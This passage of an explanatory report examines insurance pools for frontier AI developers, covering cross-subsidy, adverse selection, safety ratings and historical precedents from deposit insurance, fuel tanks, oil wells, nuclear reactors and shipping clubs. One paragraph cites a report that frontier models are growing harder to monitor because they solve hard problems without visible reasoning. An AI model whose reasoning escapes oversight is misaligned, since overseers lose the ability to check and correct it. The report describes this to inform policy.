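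A premium that rises with use is different, because it affects the price of each sale. Suppose expected losses are 1 cent per use of A's model and 3 cents per use of C's, and other costs are 10 cents per use for A and 9 cents for C. If each pays for its own risk, A can sell at 11 cents and C at 12. If they have equal sales and instead pay a uniform premium of 2 cents per use, A has to charge 12 cents and C can charge 11.

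Customers looking for the lowest price will now switch to C, although A's product costs society less. As they switch, the pool's average loss per use rises from 2 cents towards 3, which raises A's premium. The pool could therefore unravel as customers leave A, even if a mandate keeps every developer insured. This does not happen in a pension scheme, because retirees do not compete for customers.

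How much this matters depends on the size of the premium. A discount of $30 million is tiny next to Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of computing commitments. With $20 billion of cover, C's discount would be $300 million a year, which is still unlikely to determine who leads the industry. The discount could matter more where developers earn little on each sale, or to a smaller developer that pays the loading.

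### Risks that change with each model

A retiree's death rate rises slowly and predictably with age, but AI changes much faster. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete without human help is doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. Longer tasks may give an agent more time to do damage before anyone notices. A new model can also change a developer's risk even if it has no flaw, because it can do something dangerous that earlier models could not.

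A developer's risk also depends on how many people and businesses use its model. Trout and colleagues report an index in which AI use grew about 350 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, while recorded incidents grew about 100 percent a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the two years, but total incidents quadrupled. These numbers are rough because the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident.

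Rapid growth also creates a cross-subsidy. If a developer's incident rate doubles steadily over a year and the average cost per incident stays the same, a premium based on January's rate will cover only about 70 percent of the year's expected claims. If the other members are growing more slowly, they pay part of the difference. Trout and colleagues recommend linking premiums to how much AI a policyholder uses. This would account for growth in use, but not for a new model that made each use more dangerous.

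Changes in developers' risk can also make a uniform premium fairer over time. Suppose A, B and C swapped risks at random each year, with each equally likely to be the safest or the most dangerous. Each would then average $30 million a year in expected claims, the same as the uniform premium, so no developer would subsidise another in the long run. A safe developer that feared its next model might be riskier could reasonably accept a loading now in return for a discount later.

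That bargain works only if members stay in the pool. A Chilean retiree who buys an annuity cannot cancel it, but a developer with a one-year policy could leave whenever it was the safest member and return when it was not. The bargain also fails if some companies are persistently more careful than others, which seems likely.

Claims can arrive long after the risk has changed. People exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, and Trout notes that the responsible company may no longer exist by the time such claims arrive. Trout and colleagues expect shorter delays for AI because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months. Even so, if members who leave the pool owe nothing for later claims, a developer could leave before the claims from its old models arrived, and the remaining members would have to pay them.

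## Can developers or insurers tell who is safer?

Developer A wants to leave the pool because it knows that its chance of a claim is only 0.5 percent. If it did not know its own risk, it could not tell that it was overpaying. Adverse selection requires a member who knows more about its risk than its price reflects, and AI developers may or may not be in that position. A developer may know more than the insurer, or the insurer may also see the difference but have to charge everyone the same price. It is also possible that neither knows who is safer, or that a developer is confident of its own safety but mistaken.

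Suppose again that the voluntary pool offers $2 billion of cover, and that keeping a private reserve costs each developer 0.8 percent of the cover, or $16 million a year. A developer stays if the premium is at most $16 million more than its own estimate of its expected claims. The table shows where the pool settles in each case.

| Who knows what | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers know their own risk, the insurer doesn't | Leaves | Leaves | Stays, pays $60 million |
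| The insurer knows too, but must charge one price | Leaves | Leaves | Stays, pays $60 million |
| Nobody knows who is safer | Stays, pays $30 million | Stays, pays $30 million | Stays, pays $30 million |
| C wrongly believes it is as safe as A | Stays, pays $15 million | Stays, pays $15 million | Leaves |

### When the developer knows more

A developer sees its own failed tests and near misses first and can keep many of them private. In the example, this knowledge leaves only the riskiest developer in the pool. *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren 2013) examines when private information prevents an insurance market from forming.

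Hendren asked why insurers often turn customers away when they could charge them more. Between 2007 and 2009, the four largest US health insurers rejected one in seven applications for individual cover, and 12 to 23 percent of 65-year-olds had conditions that would have stopped them from buying long-term care insurance. Yet fewer than a quarter of the people whom long-term care insurers would reject went into a nursing home within five years, so a nursing home stay was still a risk they could insure against, not a certainty.

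Hendren's explanation is that these people know things an insurer cannot check. Someone who has had a stroke may know whether their children will look after them and how hard they will work at physical therapy. At any price, the people who bought insurance would mostly be those with the worst prospects, so the market would unravel.

In the model, each person has wealth w and may lose l, and knows their own chance of loss, p. Nobody can buy any insurance if, for every p below 1,

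[p/(1 − p)] × [u′(w − l)/u′(w)] ≤ E/(1 − E).

Here u′ is the value of an extra dollar at a given level of wealth, and E is the average chance of loss among people whose chance is p or higher. The left side is what a person would pay for a first small amount of cover. The right side is the cost of providing that cover if everyone riskier buys it too.

Dividing E/(1 − E) by p/(1 − p) and subtracting 1 gives the markup a developer would have to accept over its own fair price. For A, the markup is 203 percent, because the average chance among all three developers is 1.5 percent. For B it is 102 percent, and for C it is zero, since nobody is riskier. C can therefore always buy cover at its own fair price, so this small market never disappears completely. A complete collapse requires a group whose risks run up to near-certain loss, so that almost every buyer has someone riskier in the group.

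To test the theory, Hendren used a survey that asked older Americans to estimate their chances of events such as entering a nursing home, and compared their answers with what later happened. Among people whom insurers would have rejected under their own guidelines, the answers helped predict losses even after Hendren accounted for what an insurer could see. He found no clear sign of such private knowledge among people whom insurers would have accepted. For a market to exist, the rejected group would have had to accept a markup of at least 82 percent for long-term care insurance, 66 percent for disability insurance and 42 percent for life insurance.

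Hendren concludes that healthy people are similar, while sick people differ in many ways that insurers cannot see. This would also explain why annuity sellers don't reject applicants. Their most expensive customers are the healthiest, and few people know that they are exceptionally healthy.

AI developers may be more like the nursing home case, because a company can be careless in many ways that outsiders never see. Insurers might then refuse to cover a developer with visible problems at any price. Under a mandate, that developer would have to close unless the law also required someone to insure it.

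### When the insurer may not charge for what it sees

A regulator might insist on one price, or the members of a mutual might vote for it. A and B then leave for the same reasons as before, even though the pool knows they are safer. But unlike an insurer that can't tell who is safer, this pool can still use what it knows, for instance by inspecting C more often or requiring it to fix a problem before renewing its cover.

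An outside insurer with the same information, free to set its own prices, could profit from insuring A at any premium above $10 million. A would pay up to $26 million, the total expected cost of relying on its own reserve. If a mandate lets developers choose their insurer, A will probably leave the pool for such an offer. If the law names a single pool, A has to stay and overpay by $20 million. Letting the pool charge risk-rated premiums would solve the problem, since the rule itself causes it.

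### When nobody knows

Ordinary insurance is difficult to sell when nobody can estimate the chance of a loss, because the insurer has to set a price in advance. Göran Skogh and Hong Wu showed in 2005 that people facing such losses can still gain by sharing them. *Göran Skogh on Risk Sharing and Environmental Policy* (Faure and Porrini, 2017) retells the story Skogh and Wu used to explain the idea.

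Two ship owners have similar ships, cargoes, crews and routes. Neither can buy insurance and neither knows how likely a ship is to sink, but they have no reason to think one ship is in more danger than the other. They agree to split any loss equally.

Suppose two shipowners split their losses equally, and each ship is worth L and has the same unknown chance p of being lost. If the ships sink independently, each owner still expects to lose pL, but the chance of losing the full L falls from p to p², and the chance of losing half is 2p(1 − p). The variance of each owner's loss falls by half whatever p is, so a risk-averse owner gains without having to estimate p. The gain is smaller for developers whose models share flaws, and it disappears only if the models always fail together.

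In the story, more owners join, and those with more valuable ships take larger shares. The pool starts collecting payments in advance and setting safety rules. Over time the members learn which ships are riskier, and the owners of the safer ones begin to leave. The pool keeps them by adjusting the shares.

Making those adjustments requires much less knowledge than setting a premium. Suppose A, B and C agree only that B is twice as risky as A and that C is six times as risky as A. They can split every loss in the ratio 1 to 2 to 6, so that A pays about $222 million of a $2 billion claim. With the chances in the example, A's expected payments are $10 million a year, equal to its fair premium. The split would remain fair even if all three were ten times as risky as they thought.

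Equal shares can still attract members who know that their risks differ, as long as none knows whether its own risk is higher or lower than the others'. Ahmed (2007), in *Decisions under unpredictable losses*, tested this with 80 people at a Swedish university. In groups of four, each player received 80 tokens and drew a ball from a bucket, losing 40 tokens if the ball was black. Before drawing, players could share losses with others in their group, buy or sell insurance among themselves, or take the risk alone.

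In one round, all players drew from the same bucket without knowing how many of its balls were black. In another, each player had a separate bucket, also with unknown contents. In the last round, players knew that the group's four buckets held 10, 30, 50 and 70 black balls out of 100, but not who had which bucket. Players did not buy or sell insurance in any round. Ninety percent chose equal sharing in each of the first two rounds, and 85 percent did in the last.

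The result supports Skogh and Wu, but the setting favored sharing. Players sat together and talked freely, a black ball cost only 20 kronor, and nobody could secretly look into a bucket. In an earlier experiment, where losses carried over from round to round, many players chose to do nothing.

An AI developer can partly assess its own risk by testing its models. A pool whose members start out not knowing who is safer could therefore break up as testing improves and the safest members discover that they are overpaying. Better tests would also help the pool adjust each member's share, but only if members disclose the results. Faure and Porrini add that compulsory safety rules make risk sharing easier, because each member then knows that the others meet a minimum standard.

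### When the developer is wrong

If Trout is right about the winner's curse, the developer that gets ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Suppose that developer is C, which estimates its chance of a claim at 0.5 percent when the true chance is 3 percent. C leaves because it thinks the $30 million premium is three times the fair price, when it is actually half the fair price.

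With C gone, the premium falls from $30 million to $15 million, and A's loading drops from $20 million to $5 million. C's overconfidence has produced the opposite of adverse selection, because the riskiest member has left. A knows its risk and C underestimates its own, but both would complain about the $30 million premium in the same terms, so the pool could not tell from the complaint whether it had lost its safest member or its riskiest.

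C's victims are worse off if C cannot pay a $2 billion claim. A mandate helps the public most in this case because it insures the developer most likely to cause harm and least likely to buy cover, but it also doubles A's premium.

### Do the ratings show real differences?

Developers differ in the safety practices that outsiders can see. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published the most recent broad comparison, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, benchmark results and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas on the US school scale, from A (4.0) to F (0). The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas.

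The table gives the overall results and two of the six areas. The safety frameworks area covers each company's published plan for managing severe risks. The current harms area covers results more than plans, and includes safety benchmarks, privacy and reported incidents.

| Developer | Overall | Overall in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− |
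| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not rated | F | F |

The safety frameworks grades are nearly a separate comparison. SaferAI, another nonprofit, ranks companies only on their published frameworks. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but had its own experts assign the grades. Because the two rankings share indicators and evidence, agreement between them would only weakly confirm either one.

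Companies with better safety plans don't always have better safety results. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, but they scored better than Meta on current harms. A company's ranking can also change quickly. In about half a year, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

None of these grades measures expected insured losses, so a pool could not safely use them to set shares. Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, but that does not make Mistral eight times as likely to cause a claim. Expected losses also depend on how many people use a model, what they use it for and which harms a court would make the developer pay for. Mistral may well have lower expected losses than OpenAI because far fewer people use its models. Some indicators, such as whether a company endorsed a statement against building superintelligence, have little to do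 with claims.

The evidence also has gaps. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and that poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. It could not assess how well the companies protect their model weights from theft, which could lead to very large claims. The scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

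The index is more useful for showing that developers differ. If A scored well and C scored badly, A would have some reason to doubt that equal shares were fair, even if nobody could quantify either developer's risk.

### What insurers can observe

An insurer can ask for information that a developer does not publish, but experience with cyber insurance suggests that it may not get much. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses as its main evidence the long questionnaire that cyber insurers give customers to assess them. The questionnaire can establish that a company uses encryption or multi-factor authentication, but it often misses how the company has set them up, and much of the risk depends on that setup. More thorough assessments exist, but insurers worry that demanding them would drive customers to competitors.

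Most cyber premiums depend on a company's revenue or industry. A company that spends more on security often pays no less for its cover, so it has little financial reason to spend more. Insurers have also misjudged the overall risk. In 2019 and 2020 they failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims, then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI, whose failures are more varied and often go unreported.

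Trout replied in January 2026 that crude measures can work well enough. Cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that company size, scale of deployment and industry predict total losses fairly well. A premium based only on these measures still rises with a developer's activity, which discourages some risky growth. Trout adds that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and that attacking an AI model to test it is much cheaper than stress-testing a reactor.

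Both sides could be right, because they are mostly discussing different things. An insurer can predict its total claims perfectly and still charge every customer the wrong price. The pool of A, B and C breaks even when each pays $30 million, even though A is paying three times its fair premium and C is paying half. So cyber insurers' profits don't show that safe companies pay less than careless ones, which is what matters for cross-subsidy.

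Trout's nuclear example also doesn't show that insurers knew which reactors were more dangerous. By the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report had put it at once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right, which is impressive given how few reactors there were, but it was for the whole industry.

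Insurers can judge safety better when they can examine one system doing one job. According to CSIS, Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Trout and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI agents by using performance test scores instead of claims records, because past claims go out of date too quickly. Insurers would also adjust premiums for an agent's design and safeguards. Underwriters' present judgments seem less careful. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

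Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that insurers should price each task rather than the model, because the same model may be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank. The price would be based on the customer's exposure and a trace, the log of what the agent did. In a simulated portfolio, this cut the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569 per task. Under a single price, customers with little at stake had overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

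These figures show how large a cross-subsidy could be under the paper's assumptions, but they don't measure its actual size. Fixed rules based on the traces and customer details determined the losses, so a price that used the same information was bound to predict them well. The trace signal was much weaker on real coding work. Given one failed run and one successful run, it would rate the failed run as riskier about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

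Xu and colleagues also conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself. An insurer needs a defined role with limited permissions and a history of comparable tasks. A pool for frontier developers would have to cover models that millions of customers use in roles nobody has defined. The insurer of a business that uses a model can ask the model's developer for usage data, but the developer's own insurer has no comparable outside source and depends heavily on what the developer chooses to show it.

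### Too little experience to learn from

The US death rates by income that Milevsky used come from 1.4 billion person-years of data. Nine developers produce only nine developer-years of data a year, and their models change during that time. Suppose an insurer knows that a developer is either as safe as A or as risky as C, and at first considers both equally likely. After 20 claim-free years, it should put the chance that the developer is as safe as A at only 62 percent. It would need about 116 claim-free years to be 95 percent sure, even if the developer's risk never changed.

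Smaller claims are more common and would give insurers more evidence, but a developer that loses many copyright cases is not necessarily the most likely to cause a catastrophe. For the largest losses, insurers must rely mainly on tests and monitoring, which are becoming less reliable in some respects. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

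This makes a developer's models harder for the developer to understand too, so it may narrow the gap between what developers and insurers know about catastrophic risk. A would then be less sure that it was overpaying and more willing to accept equal shares. It would probably still know more than the pool about ordinary claims, such as copyright or privacy claims, and could leave if those claims made up most of the premium. Commercial insurers usually charge more for a risk they cannot estimate, so the alternatives to the pool would cost more.

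## What happened in other pools whose members differed in safety?

Insurers have almost no claims history for AI developers, but they have covered other risky businesses for decades. Banks, gas stations, oil producers, reactor operators and shipowners have taken part in schemes in which someone else pays when a member fails or has an accident. In each industry some members were much safer than others, and records survive of who joined, who left and sometimes whether those who stayed took more care.

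### Banks in Kansas

Between 1907 and 1917, eight US states set up funds to repay depositors when a bank failed. Member banks paid into the funds, and the states guaranteed nothing. In 1908 the federal government barred national banks, which hold a federal charter instead of a state one, from joining. All eight funds had stopped working by 1930.

The Kansas deposit insurance fund opened in 1909 and was voluntary. Wheelock and Wilson (1994), in *Can Deposit Insurance Increase the Risk of Bank Failure?*, explain that cautious bankers had objected to insuring the depositors of banks more likely to fail. They had some reason to complain about this cross-subsidy, because the premium was almost uniform. Each year a bank subtracted its capital from its insured deposits and paid 0.05 percent of the result. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank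 with $100,000 of insured deposits and $10,000 of capital paid $45 a year. With $15,000 of capital it would have been much safer, but it would still have paid $42.50.

The state relied on rules to keep weak banks out. Applicants had to have operated for a year, pass an examination and hold capital of at least 10 percent of their deposits. A cap on interest rates was meant to stop members from using their insured status to bid for deposits.

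These rules did not prevent adverse selection. Wheelock and Kumbhakar (1995), in *Which Banks Choose Deposit Insurance?*, found that risk-prone banks were the most likely to join when the fund opened. They also found moral hazard, which they separated from adverse selection by estimating a bank's decision to join and its risk-taking together. Simple averages can't separate them. In Wheelock and Wilson's sample, capital in 1910 averaged 18.8 percent of assets at insured banks and 23.8 percent at uninsured ones. The fund was only a year old, so this gap probably reflects who joined more than how membership changed them. By 1926 the averages had fallen to 15.0 and 17.2 percent, and the gap had narrowed.

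Farm prices collapsed in 1920, and many Kansas farmers could not repay their loans. Over the next six years, 94 insured and 28 uninsured state banks failed. Insured banks were never more than 66 percent of those eligible, but they accounted for 77 percent of these failures. Wheelock and Wilson modelled the survival of 259 banks and found that insurance had no significant effect after accounting for capital, cash reserves and other balance-sheet figures. Insured banks seem to have failed more often largely because they had less capital and, in some years, less cash. The insurance fund could see both in the banks' reports, but its premiums barely depended on them.

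Some banks joined an insurance scheme for reasons unrelated to their own risk. *Kansas' Experiment with Private Deposit Insurance* (Davison and Ramirez, 2021) describes a private company that insured mainly national banks in the state. At its peak, about half of the state's national banks belonged. The company examined applicants and charged 0.05 percent on deposits up to a bank's capital and surplus and 0.10 percent on the rest, so a thinly capitalised bank paid a higher average rate. National banks were more likely to join if neighbouring banks belonged to the state fund, presumably because they feared losing depositors. An AI developer might likewise buy cover because its rivals advertise theirs.

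The private company's smaller members still took more risk, and their ratio of capital to assets was 12 to 18 percent lower as a result. Davison and Ramirez found no increase in failures, but the company stopped guaranteeing deposits in 1922, before the worst of the farm crisis.

The state fund lasted a little longer. In June 1923 its largest member, the American State Bank of Wichita, failed, and the other members absorbed $1.4 million of the loss. From 1924 they paid the highest premium the law allowed, about 0.25 percent. Some banks withdrew and refused to pay for failures that had happened while they were members, although the law required them to.

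In 1926 the state supreme court sided with them. A departing bank had to give up only the bonds it had pledged when it joined, worth 0.5 percent of its insured deposits, or about two years of premiums at the maximum rate. The members of 1923 held $168 million of deposits, so they could have contributed at most $420,000 a year and would have needed about 14 years to cover depositors' eventual losses. Leaving was cheaper than staying, and by 1927 fewer than 10 percent of eligible banks were still members. Depositors of the failed banks never recovered 29 percent of their insured money.

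### How banks left compulsory funds

Oklahoma made membership in its deposit insurance fund compulsory for state banks, but a bank could leave by taking a national charter. Warburton (1959), in *Deposit Insurance in Eight States During the Period 1908-1930*, reports that in the fund's first two years national banks instead took state charters, and that by the end of 1909 members held 51.8 percent of the state's bank deposits.

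The largest member had failed that September. Assessments reached 1.2 percent of deposits in 1911, and banks began converting back to national charters. By 1922 members were still about half of the state's banks but held only 19.1 percent of deposits, so the remaining members were mostly small. These totals do not show that the departing banks were safer, and failures also reduced the members' share.

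In *State ex rel. West* (1915), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma held that a bank that left the state's pool by taking a national charter still owed the liabilities it had incurred as a state bank. But the bank did not have to pay for later failures, which turned out to be more expensive.

Texas required every state bank to have cover, but a bank could either join a fund that charged every member the same rate or buy a private bond or insurance policy equal to its capital stock. By August 1910, 541 banks had chosen the fund and 43 had chosen private cover.

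Gunther, Hooks and Robinson (1997), in *Adverse Selection and Competing Deposit Insurance Systems in Pre-Depression Texas*, compared the balance sheets of 940 banks at the time the banks chose their insurance. Other things equal, banks with more capital, more assets and more deposits at other banks were more likely to choose the bond, as were most of the older banks. This fits adverse selection, but the evidence is not overwhelming. Average capital ratios in the two groups were not significantly different, and the bond banks held less cash, whereas safer banks would be expected to hold more. Large, established banks may also have found it easier to get a private bond, so the sorting may partly reflect the bond sellers' choices.

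The law originally forbade switching between the two systems. Special assessments on the fund's members rose to 1.5 percent of deposits in 1921 and 1.8 percent in 1922, and the bankers demanded the right to leave. In 1925 the Texas legislature let them switch, and it weakened the bond requirement so that a bank could meet it with bonds it already owned. Departing banks were also entitled to a refund of their share of the fund's reserve, which gave them another incentive to leave. The fund's share of eligible banks fell from 96 percent in January 1925 to 8.5 percent by December 1926.

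| State | Who had to join | Way out | Membership | Insured deposits never repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Nobody | Withdraw | 66% of eligible banks in 1923, under 10% in 1927 | 29% |
| Washington | Nobody | Withdraw | 38% of eligible banks in 1920, none after 1921 | 15% |
| Oklahoma | All state banks | Take a national charter | 52% of all bank deposits in 1909, 19% in 1922 | 25% |
| Texas | All state banks, with a choice of cover | Switch to a bond, from 1925 | 96% of eligible banks in early 1925, 8.5% in late 1926 | 0% |

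Washington's fund is the closest to an AI pool in how concentrated it was. It went four years without a failure, and then in June 1921 its largest member, which held about a fifth of all deposits in the system, failed. The other members paid the maximum assessment for that year, saw that another was coming, and all withdrew. With only five or six frontier developers, an AI pool would be at least as concentrated from the start.

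Texas was the only state whose fund repaid every insured depositor without public money. Warburton estimates that the fund's members paid an average of about two-thirds of 1 percent of deposits a year, compared with an eighth of 1 percent in Kansas. These high assessments protected depositors, but they also made the banks want to leave.

Warburton doubts that insurance was the main reason the funds collapsed and puts more weight on deflation and the long farm depression. In six of the eight states, member banks failed less often than state banks in several neighbouring states. Wheelock and Wilson cite studies that found higher failure rates in states with insurance after accounting for other causes. Both could be right if insurance made banks somewhat riskier but the farm depression caused most of the failures.

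Warburton also argues that no fund could have charged enough to cover its losses while its members could run a bank outside it. If every bank had been required to join, the banks could have passed the cost on to their customers. But a state could not require national banks to join, because it had no power over them.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Gas stations keep their fuel in buried tanks, which can leak into drinking water. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to show they could pay to clean up leaks and compensate anyone harmed. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, Michigan, Illinois and Indiana soon created state funds to subsidise the cost. The funds did not base the price of cover on risk, so the owner of an old steel tank had little financial reason to replace it.

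Michigan's fund ran out of money in 1995, and owners there had to turn to private insurers, while Illinois kept its fund. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the two states to estimate the switch's effect on leaks. If leaks fell more in Michigan than in Illinois over the same years, the extra fall is unlikely to be due to changes that affected both states, such as better tanks or tighter federal rules.

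The switch is estimated to have reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. Over eight years, this prevented over 3,000 leaks and avoided more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm, or roughly $130,000 per leak.

Yin and colleagues attribute the improvement to insurers' prices, which gave owners a reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they leaked. Suppose an old tank costs $3,000 a year more to insure than a new one, and a replacement costs $2,500 a year. Replacing the tank saves the owner $500 a year if premiums reflect risk, but leaves the owner $2,500 a year worse off if the premium is the same for every tank.

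This is good evidence that risk-rated premiums can change behaviour, but it comes from a single state's switch. Anything else that changed in Michigan but not in Illinois around the same time could account for part of the effect. Owners may also be slower to report a leak when a claim would raise their premium, although federal rules require a check for contamination when a tank is permanently closed.

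Michigan's tank insurers had an easier job than AI insurers would. Owners could report a tank's age and material on a form, tanks of the same kind leaked in similar ways, and the state had thousands of them. Insurers only had to charge noticeably more for the kinds of tank that leaked most, without knowing each tank's exact chance of leaking. An AI insurer could do the same only if it knew which features of a developer indicate high risk, as age and steel construction do for a tank.

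Under the state fund, careful owners had also been paying for leaks that would not have happened if careless owners had been charged more. Ending the cross-subsidy reduced the total cost and changed how it was divided among owners.

### Oil and gas wells in Texas

An oil producer that goes bankrupt may leave unplugged wells, which can pollute the land and groundwater. A small producer with few assets is judgment-proof, so it can drill, take the profit and leave the cleanup to the state.

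A Texas law passed in 2001 required producers to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based premiums on a producer's ability to pay environmental costs and its safety history, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Much of this cover was in surety bonds. The company that issues a bond pays the state if the producer fails to clean up, and can then try to recover the money from the producer. Safe producers therefore didn't share careless producers' losses as members of a pool do, and had less reason to resent the requirement.

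Using state records, Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental record improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that it may have been doing more harm than good.

In the insurance models, the safest customers leave first because they are overcharged, but in Texas the producers under most pressure to leave were those that had been avoiding their costs. Before 2001 the public had subsidised these producers by bearing damage they could not pay for, and the law ended part of that subsidy. A mandate could have the same effect on judgment-proof AI developers.

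But insurers judged producers' wealth as well as their care. A careful producer with little money could pay more than a careless one with a lot, because the insurer was less likely to lose money on the richer producer. In Texas, larger firms did have better records on average. It is much less clear that the best-funded AI developers are also the safest, and their models reach far more people than those of smaller developers.

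The required cover was also small. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that the size of a producer's bond depends on how many wells it has. Under the schedule Texas used for years, a producer with up to 10 wells had to post $25,000 and one with 100 or more had to post $250,000. For a company with 1,000 wells, that is $250 a well, while plugging one often costs tens of thousands of dollars. In one year of the pandemic oil slump, 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas, and a wave of abandoned wells followed. The law seems to have changed which firms drilled, but not to have provided nearly enough money to clean up after the large ones that failed.

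### Nuclear reactors

Several of the AI proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law that governs who pays when a reactor accident harms the public. The Act combines two layers of cover that treat differences in safety in nearly opposite ways.

The first layer is ordinary liability insurance. Owners must buy $500 million of it for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The requirement was $450 million until January 2024, the American Nuclear Society notes. American Nuclear Insurers, the group of companies that sells the cover, considers features such as a reactor's size and location when it sets premiums. Its engineers also inspect the plants and adjust premiums for what they find. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22 percent of the cover. Even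 a large discount would therefore save a well-run plant only a few hundred thousand dollars a year, far less than it would lose by shutting down for a week.

If damage exceeds $500 million, the second layer pays by charging the owner of every large reactor in the country after the accident. The maximum charge is about $158 million per reactor, or $166 million with a 5 percent surcharge. Together, the two layers come to more than $16 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no reactor's owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year. This annual limit protects the owners but could delay payments to victims.

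Suppose an accident does $5.5 billion of damage. The insurers pay $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors split the other $5 billion equally. That comes to about $53 million per reactor, spread over three years. The owner of the reactor that had the accident pays the same $53 million for it as the others pay for each of theirs. Well-run plants get no discount, and neither inspections nor past incidents affect the bill.

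In percentage terms, this cross-subsidy is much larger than the one in the pool of A, B and C. If the average reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that used up the whole second layer, each owner could expect to pay about $150,000 a year per reactor. The fair share for a reactor with a tenth of the average risk would be $15,000, so its owner would pay ten times too much. But the difference is only $135,000 a year, which hardly matters to a company running a nuclear plant. Developer A's loading was a smaller percentage but came to $20 million a year, because its pool expected claims far more often. The nuclear industry's acceptance of equal shares is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would accept them.

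The owners have also never had to pay, because no US reactor accident, including the one at Three Mile Island, has done enough insured damage to reach the second layer. The Kansas banks accepted their obligations until they had to pay. Reactor owners would find it much harder to get out of theirs, because the assessment comes with the operating licence and they must show regulators that they could pay a year's instalment. An owner in financial trouble might still default, and a serious accident could cause that trouble by leading regulators to shut down other reactors.

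Reactor operators also insure one another through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants and the cost of long shutdowns. After Three Mile Island, the industry created both the mutual and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends teams to each plant that spend days watching how people work, and it then gives the plant a confidential rating. The teams include experienced staff from other plants. The mutual uses the ratings in setting premiums, so a badly run plant pays more.

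The inspectors know what to look for because they do the same job as the operators, and operators can be frank with them because the ratings are not public. The premium gives each member's executives a financial reason to care about the rating, although pressure from other chief executives probably matters more.

US reactors have had far fewer unplanned shutdowns since the early 1980s. How much the mutual contributed is hard to tell, because federal regulation also became stricter, operators gained experience, and there was no comparable group of American reactors outside the system. The mutual mostly covers its members' own property, so an operator that hides a problem from its peers risks its own plant, whereas an AI developer that does so may mainly risk harming other people.

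### Ships

Shipowners have run mutual liability pools since the 1850s. These pools, called protection and indemnity clubs, pay for injuries to crew and passengers, damaged cargo, oil spills and the removal of wrecks. Twelve clubs belong to the International Group, which covers about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

Each club sets a fleet's premium mainly from the fleet's own claims over several years, along with the size, age and type of its ships and where they sail. Inspectors examine older ships, and a club can refuse to renew cover until the owner makes repairs. A large fleet has many small claims, such as those for injured sailors and water-damaged cargo, so a few years of records help a club judge how well the fleet is run.

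Very large claims are too rare for that, so the clubs share them. In 2025 each club paid the first $10 million of a claim itself, the group shared the part between $10 million and $100 million, and the clubs together bought reinsurance for the next $3 billion. Each club's contribution to the shared part depends partly on the claims it has brought to the group. A club that accepts careless members therefore eventually pays more, which gives it a reason to reject them or charge them properly. An AI mutual could share claims this way only if other AI mutuals formed.

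Competition between clubs could undermine the pricing. If a club attracted a fleet with an unreasonably low premium, its existing members would have to cover the shortfall, and a fleet with a bad record could keep moving to whichever club was most eager to grow. The clubs have therefore agreed to limit undercutting when a ship changes clubs. For the first year, the new club generally can't charge less than the old club's price, unless that price is unreasonable.

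The agreement reduces cross-subsidy, but it looks a lot like price-fixing. The European Commission has examined it several times. In 1999 the Commission approved the agreement after requiring changes that let clubs compete on their administrative costs, and in 2012 it closed a later investigation without taking action. The agreement can also hurt a safe owner whose club overcharges it, if a rival would have offered a fairer price.

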